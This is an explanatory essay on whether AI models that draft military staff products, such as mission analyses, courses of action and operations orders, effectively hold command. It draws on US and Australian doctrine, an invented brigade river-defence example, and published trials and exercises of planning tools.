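# Does an AI that drafts military plans and options hold command?

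## What is command, and what does a staff do for a commander?

Military planning divides the work between a commander, who decides, and a staff, the officers who gather information, work out options and write the orders. Language models can now do part of that writing. In *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) propose that AI condense field reports on their way up to decision-makers, and it is easy to imagine extending this until a model writes everything a commander reads. On one view, that changes nothing important, because the commander can still refuse any plan. On another, whoever writes the summaries and options for many headquarters shapes what happens even without giving orders.

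A language model is a program that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. If a user gives it patrol reports and asks for a summary, the model writes one by repeating that prediction, adding each new piece to the text it uses to predict the next. The prediction itself doesn't include checking the facts on the ground, so a wrong sentence can read as smoothly as a right one. Army doctrine writers, who use such a tool to help produce manuals, compare it in DefenseScoop's report to "a resourceful and motivated young officer" who may lack some of the facts.

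### Who may command

Command, in the US definition, is the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Officer at Work*, trace almost the same wording to the Army's 1923 field regulations and link command to authority, responsibility and accountability. Authority is the recognised power to direct a force, granted by statute, regulations and the next commander up. Responsibility is the duty to carry out the mission and look after the people under command. Accountability means answering for the result. Swain and Pierce doubt that anyone can have responsibility without both authority and accountability.

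An officer gets command only by appointment or, temporarily, by succession when the previous commander can no longer serve or loses the post. The Army's regulation on command policy, which Swain and Pierce quote, limits command to commissioned and warrant officers and bars civilians other than the President and the Secretary of Defense. A computer program has neither a rank nor an assignment, so under these rules it cannot hold command, however much of the plan it writes. The rules establish who has the right to decide, but not who effectively controls what is decided.

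The bare definition also covers less than officers expect of a commander. The 1923 regulations went on to require that "his must be the master mind", and an Air Force manual that Swain and Pierce cite lists planning the use of forces as part of command. Commanders largely hand this planning to their staffs.

### What a staff officer may do in the commander's name

US Army doctrine lets a commander delegate authority to a staff officer but never responsibility. For instance, a brigade commander may let the supply officer settle all questions about fuel without asking first. The battalions must then follow the supply officer's messages about fuel as if the commander had written them, but the commander is still responsible if the trucks run out. A staff officer who signs such an order adds the phrase "For the Commander" to show that it carries the commander's authority. Outside the delegated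 areas, the same officer can advise a battalion commander or ask a favour, but cannot give the battalion orders.

Most staff officers report to the commander through someone else. Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014) describes the usual arrangement, in which the commander delegates the running of the staff to a chief of staff, or in smaller units an executive officer, and the heads of the main sections answer to that person. At least one other person therefore normally reads a draft before the commander does, and can send it back.

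The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines command almost as American doctrine does, and it too allows staff officers to decide and act in the commander's name in specified areas while the commander stays accountable. It states more bluntly that commanders answer for what happens on their watch "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". Its example is a 2017 American raid in Yemen in which a serviceman died and between four and twelve civilians became casualties, after which the head of US Central Command publicly took responsibility for the whole operation. Criminal liability is narrower. Under the Australian criminal code, a commander is liable for a subordinate's breach of the law of war only if he or she knew of it, or was reckless about it, and failed to take reasonable measures. A commander misled by a bad summary would therefore still be accountable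 for the outcome, but might well have committed no crime.

Unlike the US definition, the Australian text says that the practice of command "depends on actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology." It does not list those actions, though it places judgement and timely decisions at the centre of the art of command.

### How a plan gets made

Three manuals contain the US Army's doctrine on command and staff work. ADP 6-0, *Mission Command* (2019), covers command and control, meaning the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander. FM 6-0 covers how commanders and staffs organise themselves, and FM 5-0 covers planning. The Army released both field manuals in 2022 (*New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*). *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper from the Army's lessons-learned centre, uses a later edition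 of FM 5-0, from November 2024.

The central method in FM 5-0 is the military decision-making process, or MDMP, which turns a mission into an order. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) sets out its seven steps: receipt of mission; mission analysis; the development, analysis, comparison, and approval of courses of action; and production of the order. The invented case that follows shows who writes what.

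Suppose a brigade of 4,000 soldiers has to keep an enemy division from crossing a river for three days while its parent division prepares a new line further back. The river has two bridges, and the enemy should arrive in 48 hours. A common rule of thumb gives a headquarters a third of the available time for planning and leaves the rest to the units below it, so the brigade staff has 16 hours.

Planning begins with **receipt of mission**, when the division's order arrives with several hundred pages of annexes. The brigade's operations section picks out the tasks, draws up a timetable and sends the battalions a warning order, a short notice of what is coming. The colonel who commands the brigade reads the body of the order and hears a ten-minute account of the annexes. She then gives her initial guidance on how many options she wants, how much of the full process to attempt and what worries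 her most. This is her first chance to shape the plan, and she does so without hearing about anything in the annexes that the staff thought minor.

**Mission analysis.** An observer of staff exercises complains in the U.S. Army's *Planning* that staffs tend to jump straight to courses of action. According to the observer, FM 5-0 proposes spending 30 per cent of the time on mission analysis and 20 per cent on the next step. For the brigade, that would be just under five hours and a little over three.

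In those five hours about two hundred reports reach the intelligence section. One patrol reports tractor tracks that enter the water at a bend eight kilometres south of the lower bridge and come out on the far side. The intelligence officer's map marks that stretch as too deep to ford, so he assumes the report is a mistake. His one-page intelligence summary, which covers what the enemy is doing and what the section expects next, omits the tracks. The other sections maintain running estimates, which are assessments of the situation in each section's own field. *Exercising Command and Control*, a chapter in an older Army manual, describes how staffs build these estimates during planning and update them continuously afterwards. The supply section estimates that the artillery has enough ammunition for two days of heavy fighting.

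The staff uses this to prepare a briefing, a proposed mission statement and a list of criteria for judging the options. The colonel corrects the mission statement and issues her commander's intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and how things should stand at the end. Her intent is that the brigade will hold the enemy on the far bank for three days so that the division can form its line, and that the brigade must still be fit to fight when it withdraws. She also issues more detailed planning guidance. The intent and guidance are her strongest tools because no option exists yet and the staff must fit every option to them.

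**Course-of-action development.** A course of action is one candidate plan. The Sri Lanka Navy's similar doctrine describes it as a "broadly stated potential solution". Under that doctrine, planners should already have an approved mission statement, the commander's intent, an initial risk assessment, planning guidance and the commander's first list of critical information needs from the mission analysis before they draft one. Under the American guide, the staff compares the strength of the two sides, generates options, places units on the map, refines the concept, assigns headquarters to control the units, and prepares a sketch and a written statement for each option.

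The brigade's planners produce three options. Option A puts most of the force close to the bank at both bridges. Option B leaves a thin screen on the river and holds two battalions back to strike whatever gets across. Option C destroys both bridges and defends from the hills behind. One captain also thought of a raid over the river to slow the enemy, but he dropped it for lack of boats, and the colonel never hears about it. None of the three options places troops at the bend, because none of the planners knew about the tracks.

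The colonel can intervene here too. In Marine Corps University's *COA Selection*, a lesson on the Marines' planning process, the commander may choose which options go forward, change them, or combine two. She moves the demolition of the lower bridge from option C to option A and drops the rest of C.

**Course-of-action analysis.** The staff now war-games plans A and B. The operations officer makes a move, the intelligence officer answers as the enemy, and the operations officer responds. The guide says planners can work through the ground in belts across the front, follow one avenue of approach at a time, or draw a box around a single critical area. The staff uses the box, which is the quickest method, and draws it around the upper bridge, so the game doesn't test either plan anywhere else. The colonel sees the results and perhaps a matrix showing which unit does what and when.

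Real staffs often do less than this. The foreword to an older Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, reports that units short of time often omit steps. Harrell writes that in division exercises, Army observers typically see planners develop a course of action, often without enough scrutiny from the rest of the staff, and then go directly to choosing targets without war-gaming it. The commander then gets a plan that looks finished but has not been tested. This evidence consists of observations from training rather than measured rates, but it comes from people whose job is to watch staffs plan.

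**Comparison.** The staff scores both options against the criteria from the mission analysis, three points for the best mark and one for the worst. Option A gets 3 for time gained, 1 for keeping losses down and 3 for simplicity. Option B gets 2, 3 and 1. If time gained counts double, A wins by 10 to 8. If losses count double instead, B wins by 9 to 8. The staff's choice of weights therefore decides which option it recommends. The colonel may see the weights on a slide and can change them, but if she looks only at the totals, she accepts the weights the staff chose.

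When people say that the commander decides, they usually mean **approval**. Marine Corps University's *COA Comparison and Decision* leaves the choice to the commander, after the options are compared against the criteria, and bases the order on the approved course of action. The colonel can approve A as it stands, modify it, take B against the staff's advice, or reject both and send everyone back to work. Rejecting both would leave the staff short of time, since more than half of the 16 hours has gone. She can also ask why nobody is watching the river south of the lower bridge. If she does, the intelligence officer may remember the tractor tracks, and the plan will change. But she would have to think of the question herself, because nothing on the slides would prompt it.

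**Production of the order.** The operations section turns the approved option into an operations order, which directs the subordinate units. It describes the situation, states the mission and the commander's intent, groups the units, explains the concept of the operation, and gives each unit its tasks and the instructions that keep units from getting in one another's way. The colonel reads the main body and signs. The battalions receive it as her order, and the southern battalion learns from it that it has a quiet sector. The order is legally hers, although she wrote perhaps a paragraph of it.

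The staff keeps planning after fighting starts. It amends the order with shorter fragmentary orders while it plans the next phase, and the commander's separate chances to intervene begin to merge. In the division that Harrell describes, a cell to which the Army allots nine people plans the operations beyond the next fight, and with full manning it can work through all seven steps in about two days. Harrell advises using a single meeting, the plans update brief, as the mission-analysis briefing, the approval briefing and the occasion for the general's guidance.

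## How much of the planning do AI models now draft?

In trials, language models have drafted complete courses of action, the enemy's moves in a war game, and much of the text of a mission analysis. Much less is public about what they write in working headquarters. The US military has given chatbots to more than a million people and announced planning tools for several of its largest commands. But the announcements mostly describe what the tools are for, and the number of chatbot users doesn't show how many use them to write plans.

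### Tools in service and on order

GenAI.mil, a website through which US defence personnel can use commercial AI models, has the widest reach. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of more than three million. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) counts 1.5 million users after about six months, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) puts the total close to 1.7 million at the start of July. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). It had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk.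 A federal judge ruled that designation illegal in late August.

GenAI.mil's models are cleared for sensitive but not classified information, so an officer can use them to summarise a regulation or draft an unclassified supply plan, but not to write a secret operations order. The department expects ChatGPT to help with document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Vincent mentions filling out travel forms as one use. The 1.7 million may therefore include many people doing paperwork. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) writes that the Pentagon's staff officers still do essentially what their predecessors did in 1956: making charts, writing papers, giving briefings and coordinating with other offices. He is describing the Pentagon rather than a field headquarters, and he wants more automation, but he has done the job himself.

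Plans for real operations are usually classified, so a model can draft much of this planning only if it runs on a classified network. The Department of War (legally the Department of Defense) announced on 1 May 2026 that seven companies would deploy AI on such networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*, 2026). At least one model was already on a classified network. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the Army War College in July 2025 in which officers used OpenAI's GPT-4o on such a network through a system named Donovan. Scale AI, which sells Donovan, lists authorisations for secret and top-secret systems in *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*.

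The Department of War launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, MeriTalk reports. Of the department's plans, it comes closest to having a model write whatever a commander reads. It uses agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps, such as searching a database and then writing up the results. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners, and the software builds on work by the companies Palantir and Lumbra. The department says that the network doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

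If Agent Network works as officials describe, it will pick out which reports matter and write the options, both of which the brigade staff did in the river example. The announcement includes a promise of testing during development and fielding, but no test results. The Department of War strategy that set up the project in January called for "agent development and experimentation". The department also doesn't specify which networks the agents run on, though a tool that reads intelligence systems presumably needs access to classified ones.

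Some evidence also comes from a real war. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical specialists sat with operators at US Transportation Command during the war with Iran and built dozens of prototype applications, including AI bots. The staff was using AI under operational pressure, but Transportation Command moves people and cargo, and planning that movement is only part of planning a campaign.

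### Thunderforge and its 36 per cent

Thunderforge is a project built specifically for planners. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave Scale AI a contract for a prototype, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive it first (DefenseScoop, 2025). The Unit wanted help with "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (quoted in Defense One, 2025). That June, Indo-Pacific Command was about to use the project's tools in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

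The most ambitious part of the project was still to come in January 2026. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, written for Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action.

The company also advertises a measured result, but describes it inconsistently. A sponsored page, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, offers to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 per cent, while the company's own website ties the same figure to mission analysis alone. A news digest, *Media Monitor* (2026), relays a Breaking Defense item about the company's eBook and also ties the figure to mission analysis. The digest credits independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and adds that the teams with AI matched or beat the control groups on quality.

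In the river example, cutting the time for mission analysis by 36 per cent would save the brigade about an hour and three quarters, or 11 per cent of its 16 hours. That would still help a staff with an enemy division on the way, but it is less than a third of the saving advertised on the sponsored page. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement came before any such test and contains no figure. The 36 per cent is a vendor's claim until someone publishes who ran the test, how many teams took part and what the task was. In a paper on wargaming and experimentation, Scale AI itself complains that current military practice produces promising pilots but "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing.

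### Mission analysis

Thad Weist, an instructor at the Army's Command and General Staff College, and Skyler Kepley, a student there, describe a more detailed trial of the same step in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students at the college, which teaches staff work to mid-career officers, did a mission analysis in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two other students built agents on a Palantir platform, using models roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and had them produce the same briefing.

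One agent read the order, its annexes, Army doctrine and the commander's guidance, and wrote the running estimates and lists of tasks, constraints and risks. An intelligence agent read only the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine, and wrote up the terrain and the enemy. A third, acting as executive officer, combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and proposed criteria for judging courses of action. The last agent made the slides using only what the other agents had written, without access to the original order.

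The 14 students needed about five hours (the parts Weist and Kepley list add up to five and a half). The pair needed two, including one to set up the agents. That is roughly 70 person-hours against four. Weist and Kepley found the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'. But the agents could not draw maps, which a mission analysis needs, and their briefing left out items such as risk assessments because the instructions had gaps. Weist and Kepley scored the agents' briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on visuals.

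Those percentages measure how closely the agent's products matched the human staff's, not how accurate they were. A score of 100 would mean an exact match. If the 14 students had misread the enemy, an agent that made the same mistake would have scored well. The scores come from a single trial, and the paper's authors assigned them.

The agents also had an easier job than the intelligence officer in the river example, because they started from tidy scenario documents rather than raw reports. The trial therefore can't show whether a model would have kept the tractor tracks. But with the trial's design, if an earlier agent dropped such a detail, the agent that made the slides had no way to get it back.

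*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that at the Marine Corps' equivalent college, a small number of students had access to a model in four of the five planning exercises in 2024–25 and could choose when to use it. Surveys and the vendor's usage data show that they used it mostly at the start of planning, especially for mission analysis. Those who kept using it reported better answers, but they may have been the students who were good at using it.

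Students were most willing to use the model outside their own field. An artillery officer playing a supply or information planner was much keener on it than he was when the subject was artillery. In the final exercise, which had bigger staffs and more people working in their own specialities, students often found the model's answers redundant and asked one another instead. It makes sense to consult a model about an unfamiliar subject, but an officer is also least likely to notice its mistakes there. Chapa and Cantu publish no usage rates and no grades for the plans, so their study shows where students found the model worth using but not whether it improved their work.

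### Courses of action

Army researchers had a language model writing courses of action by early 2024. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo some military doctrine, a mission and a list of units, then tested its plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where a task force had to cross a river and seize an objective. The model produced plans within seconds. Human feedback improved them, and the best version's average score came within 3.4 per cent of an expert player's, although its side lost more units. The expert had the advantage of redirecting units throughout the battle, while the model gave its commands once, at the start. But the enemy was the game's built-in program, which helped the model by mostly defending fixed positions.

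The Air Force has since run the best-known tests, a series called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second, software teams had two weeks to build tools to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. The tools generated ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to generate three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the machine options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, like choosing a sensor that doesn't suit the weather.

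The third sprint took place in September 2025 at a Las Vegas site belonging to a unit from Nellis Air Force Base. Six companies and one in-house team brought tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools produced options in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

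The large gap reflects only the best tool, which scored 97 per cent, and Henley gives no scores for the others. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The company behind the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form its software could use. The human planners were mostly air specialists working on problems from other fields. They used unclassified stand-ins for their normal systems, and the organisers deliberately put them under time pressure. Ohlund judged none of the companies' tools ready for operational use. In his project's framework, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

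The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. The third sprint is therefore weak evidence that the tools no longer made the kind of error Claude described after the second. "Viable" is also a modest standard. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a plan is viable if it could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces, so a viable plan may not be the best one or even a good one. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

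The Army War College was much less impressed. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from experiments with theatre-level staff officers that language models cannot calculate reliably, truly reason about space, or reliably remember anything beyond the text they can take in at once. A planner needs these abilities to work out fuel, place units on a map and keep track of a campaign that lasts for weeks. In the July 2025 game, Donovan recommended a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. One of them still defended the plan because the machine had approved it.

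In another exercise that month, students wrote a US response to a Chinese cyberattack without mentioning Taiwan, and Donovan didn't mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf argue from this that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. One exercise is weak evidence for that claim, especially since the students missed Taiwan too. A safer, narrower reading is that the model worked with the subjects its users and documents gave it, and Taiwan wasn't among them.

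The Nellis and War College results can both be right. The Nellis companies built tools for one kind of problem and could prepare the data in advance, so their software handled fuel, timing and routes, while the War College officers put open-ended questions to GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from their games anecdotal and accept that the technology has already advanced, so their findings are a poor guide to the limits of late-2026 models.

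### War-gaming the options

*Accelerating Decision-Making*, in Small Wars Journal, describes another trial at the Command and General Staff College. Weist, Kepley and a third officer, Braxton Musgrove, had a model decide how the enemy reacted and who won each exchange in a war game. For the first course of action, they told the model in detail what every friendly element was doing. The results kept favouring the friendly side, and people repeatedly had to correct them. For the second, they ran two copies of the model, one with the same detailed prompt and one with only the main effort and the key tasks. The staff found the results from the shorter prompt far more realistic.

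In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model left the friendly side with 75 per cent of its strength and cut the enemy to 40 per cent, which the staff thought too optimistic. When they asked the model why, its output attributed the result to the battalion's air and artillery support. The staff had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have little effect. They reran the turn with weak air and artillery support, and the friendly side ended with 55 per cent of its strength.

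The reruns show that the model's numbers move in a sensible direction when support gets weaker. Weist, Kepley and Musgrove take this as proof that the model's logic was sound, but that would need an independent figure for what the battalion would really have lost, which nobody had. The exchange also exposed an assumption that the staff had not noticed, which is a good reason to hold a war game. The problem with the first prompt matters just as much, because a planner could tilt the result towards a favoured option by describing it more fully, perhaps without realising it.

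The college later ran a larger AI-enabled war game in November 2025. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the game helped inexperienced planners apply doctrine. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) shows staff groups meeting to check the enemy reactions the model generated. In an experiment described in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), faculty also had a model play the students' superior headquarters during a simulated battle.

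### Step by step

There is less evidence for the end of the process. Palantir has demonstrated a chatbot that suggests what an enemy unit might be and proposes responding with an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team. Once a commander has chosen, the chatbot plans routes and assigns jamming equipment, according to NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*. Palantir was demonstrating its own product, and there are no grades for the output. The table compares the published work with the seven steps of the military decision-making process.

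| Step | What models have drafted | Setting and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | A planning timeline, but no warning order | Small Wars Journal: part of a classroom trial of mission analysis |
| Mission analysis | Running estimates, task lists, written accounts of terrain and enemy, problem and mission statements | Small Wars Journal: one trial on tidy documents; no maps, and gaps such as risk assessments |
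| Course-of-action development | Complete options, mostly for air operations and problems that cut across services | Henley: 97 per cent viable for the best tool, on data its maker had prepared. Wilcox and Metcalf: a plan that ignored resource limits |
| Course-of-action analysis | Enemy reactions and the result of each turn | Small Wars Journal: classroom trial; results shifted with the wording of the prompt |
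| Comparison | Proposed criteria, but no weights or scores | Small Wars Journal: the same mission-analysis trial |
| Approval | Nothing | Department of War: commanders keep every decision |
| Production of the order | Routes and jamming assignments, but no full operations order | NDTV: company demonstration |

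## Why might the decision stay with the commander?

The colonel in the river example had an entirely human staff, and she still approved her plan without hearing about the tractor tracks. People who expect commanders to keep control when models draft plans can accept that such omissions happen. They argue that a commander has several ways to shape a plan and catch its flaws, and that she keeps all of them when a program writes some of the text.

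### Aims, refusals and other people

Planning starts from what the commander wants. In the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2019), the commander personally leads the conceptual part of planning, such as understanding the problem and deciding what the outcome should be. The staff then works out most of the specifics, such as fuel and movement times. Under the Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a staff guide to the seven planning steps, the commander can also name options for the staff to examine and rule out others in advance. A model that drafts plans after receiving this guidance is working towards aims the commander chose, and people can check its draft against them.

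But one aim usually leaves room for several plans. Options A and B both fit the colonel's intent, yet they put her battalions in different places and risk different numbers of lives. A drafter could favour either without departing from the intent. The colonel also forms her aims partly from what the staff tells her. Staff officers normally propose the problem statement, and the guide includes the warning that "How the problem is formulated leads to particular solutions." If they describe her problem in terms of two bridges, she will look for ways to hold them. She might consider other plans if they described it in terms of the river.

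Under the same guide, the commander can also reject or change the staff's options, or give the staff an entirely different plan, which it must then analyse. The staff's list therefore doesn't limit her choice. The colonel was free to choose the captain's raid across the river all along, but she needed a reason to refuse two plans that looked sound, with time running short. The right to reject a plan works well when the commander can see its faults, but much less well when the briefing leaves something out.

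The colonel also doesn't depend on the staff alone for information. Under *FM 3-0* (2022), the U.S. Army's operations manual, subordinate headquarters as well as the staff supply the commander with relevant information. She can telephone a battalion commander, question a liaison officer from the next brigade, ask the division what it knows, or send scouts to look at the river. She also sets the list of critical information, though the staff nominates items for it. After she issues the order, her battalion commanders usually give confirmation briefs, in which they explain their tasks to her as they understand them. If the patrol that found the tracks came from the southern battalion, that battalion's commander could mention them then.

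This argument is good as long as the other people learned about the situation from a different source. If the battalion and the division both rely on the brigade's intelligence summary, they will agree with it, and the colonel will learn nothing new from their agreement. Subordinates can also have their own reasons to mislead. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths to please superiors who measured progress by the body count. Confirmation briefs also come late, when correcting the plan means changing an order that the battalions already have.

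Staff officers should also have checked a draft before the commander sees it. Three captains who used AI on a brigade staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, rely heavily on this check in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. They write that their section chiefs caught the machine's errors because the chiefs refused to treat its output as validated. Under Army doctrine, a senior officer also reads the whole order, or hears the sections brief it, to find gaps and contradictions, and the staff compares it with the orders of higher and neighbouring headquarters.

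Such checks are best at finding mistakes that are visible in the text, such as an annex that puts a company on the wrong bank. But if the intelligence officer has left out the tracks, a search for contradictions will find none, because the order, the annexes and the map will all agree. Checking also takes effort, and how much effort people put into checking a fluent machine draft has to be measured in experiments.

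The last argument is from precedent. Human staffs have always chosen much of what commanders read, and nobody thinks that a brigade's intelligence officer commands the brigade. If an officer who writes nearly all of an order doesn't command, a program that writes the same words doesn't either. The captains come close to this argument when they describe AI's proper role as "artificial staff support".

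That is correct as a statement about formal authority, but it doesn't establish who has real authority, meaning effective control over what the commander decides. Whether human staffs have sometimes had real authority is a historical question. The comparison also leaves out much of what limits a human staff officer. The colonel can ask her intelligence officer what he left out, and he may remember the tracks. Over several months she can learn that he trusts maps too much, and she can replace him. His habits affect only one brigade, while the same model may draft for many. She can question a model too, and if it still has access to the reports, it may search them faster than he could. But when she asks why it omitted something, it generates a plausible answer that may not give the real cause.

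### The 101st Airborne's brigade at Fort Polk

The captains' brigade, the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, tried this division of labour in April 2026 at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where Army units fight a simulated enemy. It had spent the previous year preparing, and it used AI throughout its planning. According to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), its staff fed doctrine into language models and built their own bots for personnel, logistics, intelligence and other work.

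When the division's order arrived, a tool listed its tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. The captains say the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), Colonel Ryan Bell, who commanded the brigade, says it took under half an hour. A second tool then drafted much of the mission analysis. Officers still had to validate the essential tasks and judge the assumptions and risks, but the operations officer went into the briefing with a working document instead of a folder of marked-up notes.

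The brigade's lead plans officer, Bell and the operations officer built the courses of action by hand at the map instead of asking AI for them. Bell also reserved the commander's intent for himself, telling reporters, "That's my responsibility."

The staff returned to AI once they had a plan to write down. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the plans officer talked through a complex defence for 20 minutes, covering the terrain, routes, objectives and likely changes of plan, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription tool recorded the discussion, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade operations order in the Army's format. AI then helped keep the timelines, task lists and matrices consistent as the plan changed. The executive officer also used a tool to generate difficult questions for the staff,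 such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main effort broke through half an hour early.

The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours. Under the one-third rule of thumb, that pace suits an operation about 69 hours away and leaves the battalions 46 hours. The captains say most brigades are slower at a training centre, though they give no figures for other brigades. Bell says the time saved let his staff do more war-gaming, which Army observers often see staffs skip. If he is right, the tools gave him a better-tested plan to decide on, which is probably the most practical benefit the optimists can cite.

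The talk-through also gave the officers favourable conditions for checking the model's work. They had worked out the plan on the map before the model drafted the order, so they could compare the draft with what they had said half an hour earlier. Over the rotation, the staff found wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate their movement), travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, and control measures that the model had made up, with plausible names that appeared nowhere in the original order. The captains warn that any of these errors, if published and carried out, could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a meeting with another unit.

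They attribute the catches to "training and discipline, not luck". That may be so, but they don't give the number of errors, and nobody can list the ones the section chiefs missed. Their examples are also all mistakes in what the model wrote, rather than things it left out.

The brigade's officers drew their plans by hand, but AI helped produce the picture of the enemy they worked from, and omissions there would matter. In ten days of operations, the brigade's intelligence section received more than 25,000 spot reports, or about one every 35 seconds, and according to Breaking Defense, AI processed all of them. "Processed" could mean anything from sorting the reports to summarising them, and neither Bell nor the captains explain how officers checked the results against the originals. If one of those reports had been about tractor tracks at a river bend, whether the planners heard of it might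 have depended on the software.

This is weak evidence for any general claim. The captains are writing about their own unit, and no similar brigade planned the same operations without AI for comparison. They acknowledge that the tools ran in a "benign, connected, unclassified" setting, without the jamming and secrecy of a real campaign. The rotation does show that people can keep making the main choices while a model does much of the staff's writing. We don't know how much of the speed came from the tools or how many errors got through.

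### If models write the options too

Bell and his captains give different reasons for building the options by hand. Bell says language models are bad at courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The captains' reasons are partly about ability too, since they think this step needs tactical imagination and a feel for terrain. But they also think a supporting role for AI is right under Army doctrine, because a headquarters decides at this step what will be decisive and what risks to run.

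Bell's reason could disappear with a better model, or with specialised software like the best tool at Nellis, whose options for air operations were nearly all workable. The captains' reason would remain. They conclude from it that units should prohibit AI from writing the commander's intent, the decisive operation or any product that needs approval "without explicit human validation". Read literally, though, that rule would let a model write all three if somebody validated them.

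Other parts of the Army are trying the arrangement that Bell avoided. In July 2026, COA-GPT, the planning software first tested on a video game, was part of Project Convergence, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders can tell the software what they want by drawing on a shared map, and it helps them generate and compare options. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says, "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI." The announcement contains no results, and it lists generative AI's effect on the responsibilities of planning staffs as a subject for future research.

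When a model writes the options, the argument from aims still works for a colonel who writes her own intent, as commanders of brigades and smaller units do under the Army's staff guide. The argument is weaker at higher levels, because the guide allows the staff to draft the intent for the commander to approve or edit, especially in larger headquarters working on several plans at once. Agent Network is meant for some of the largest commands. If they follow the same practice, a model could draft both the aim and the options, and checking the options against the aim would reveal much less.

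AI makes it easier for a commander to refuse the plans she is given. A colonel who can get new options in seconds could reject both plans and still have most of her time left, which a human staff could never offer her. But the new options would come from the same reports as the first. If those reports omit the tracks, the model could write a hundred options that all leave the bend empty. She would do better to ask where else the enemy could cross, or to send someone to look.

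The checks by staff officers are weakened most. At Fort Polk, the officers could compare each draft with a plan they had made themselves. When the model makes the plan, they can still check the fuel, distances and unit names, but they have no plan of their own to compare it with. To judge whether the plan is good, or whether a better one was left out, they would have to redo some of the work the model was supposed to save them.

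A commander can still get information from sources other than the AI, whoever drafts the options. A brigade commander, for example, can phone a battalion commander who has walked the riverbank and knows something that didn't come from the brigade's software. That only helps if commanders still phone when a finished-looking set of plans is already on the screen.

The argument from precedent becomes harder for optimists to use as a model takes over more of a staff's work. The model's role is then more like that of human staff officers, so any influence those officers have had over commanders is a reason to expect the model to have similar influence.

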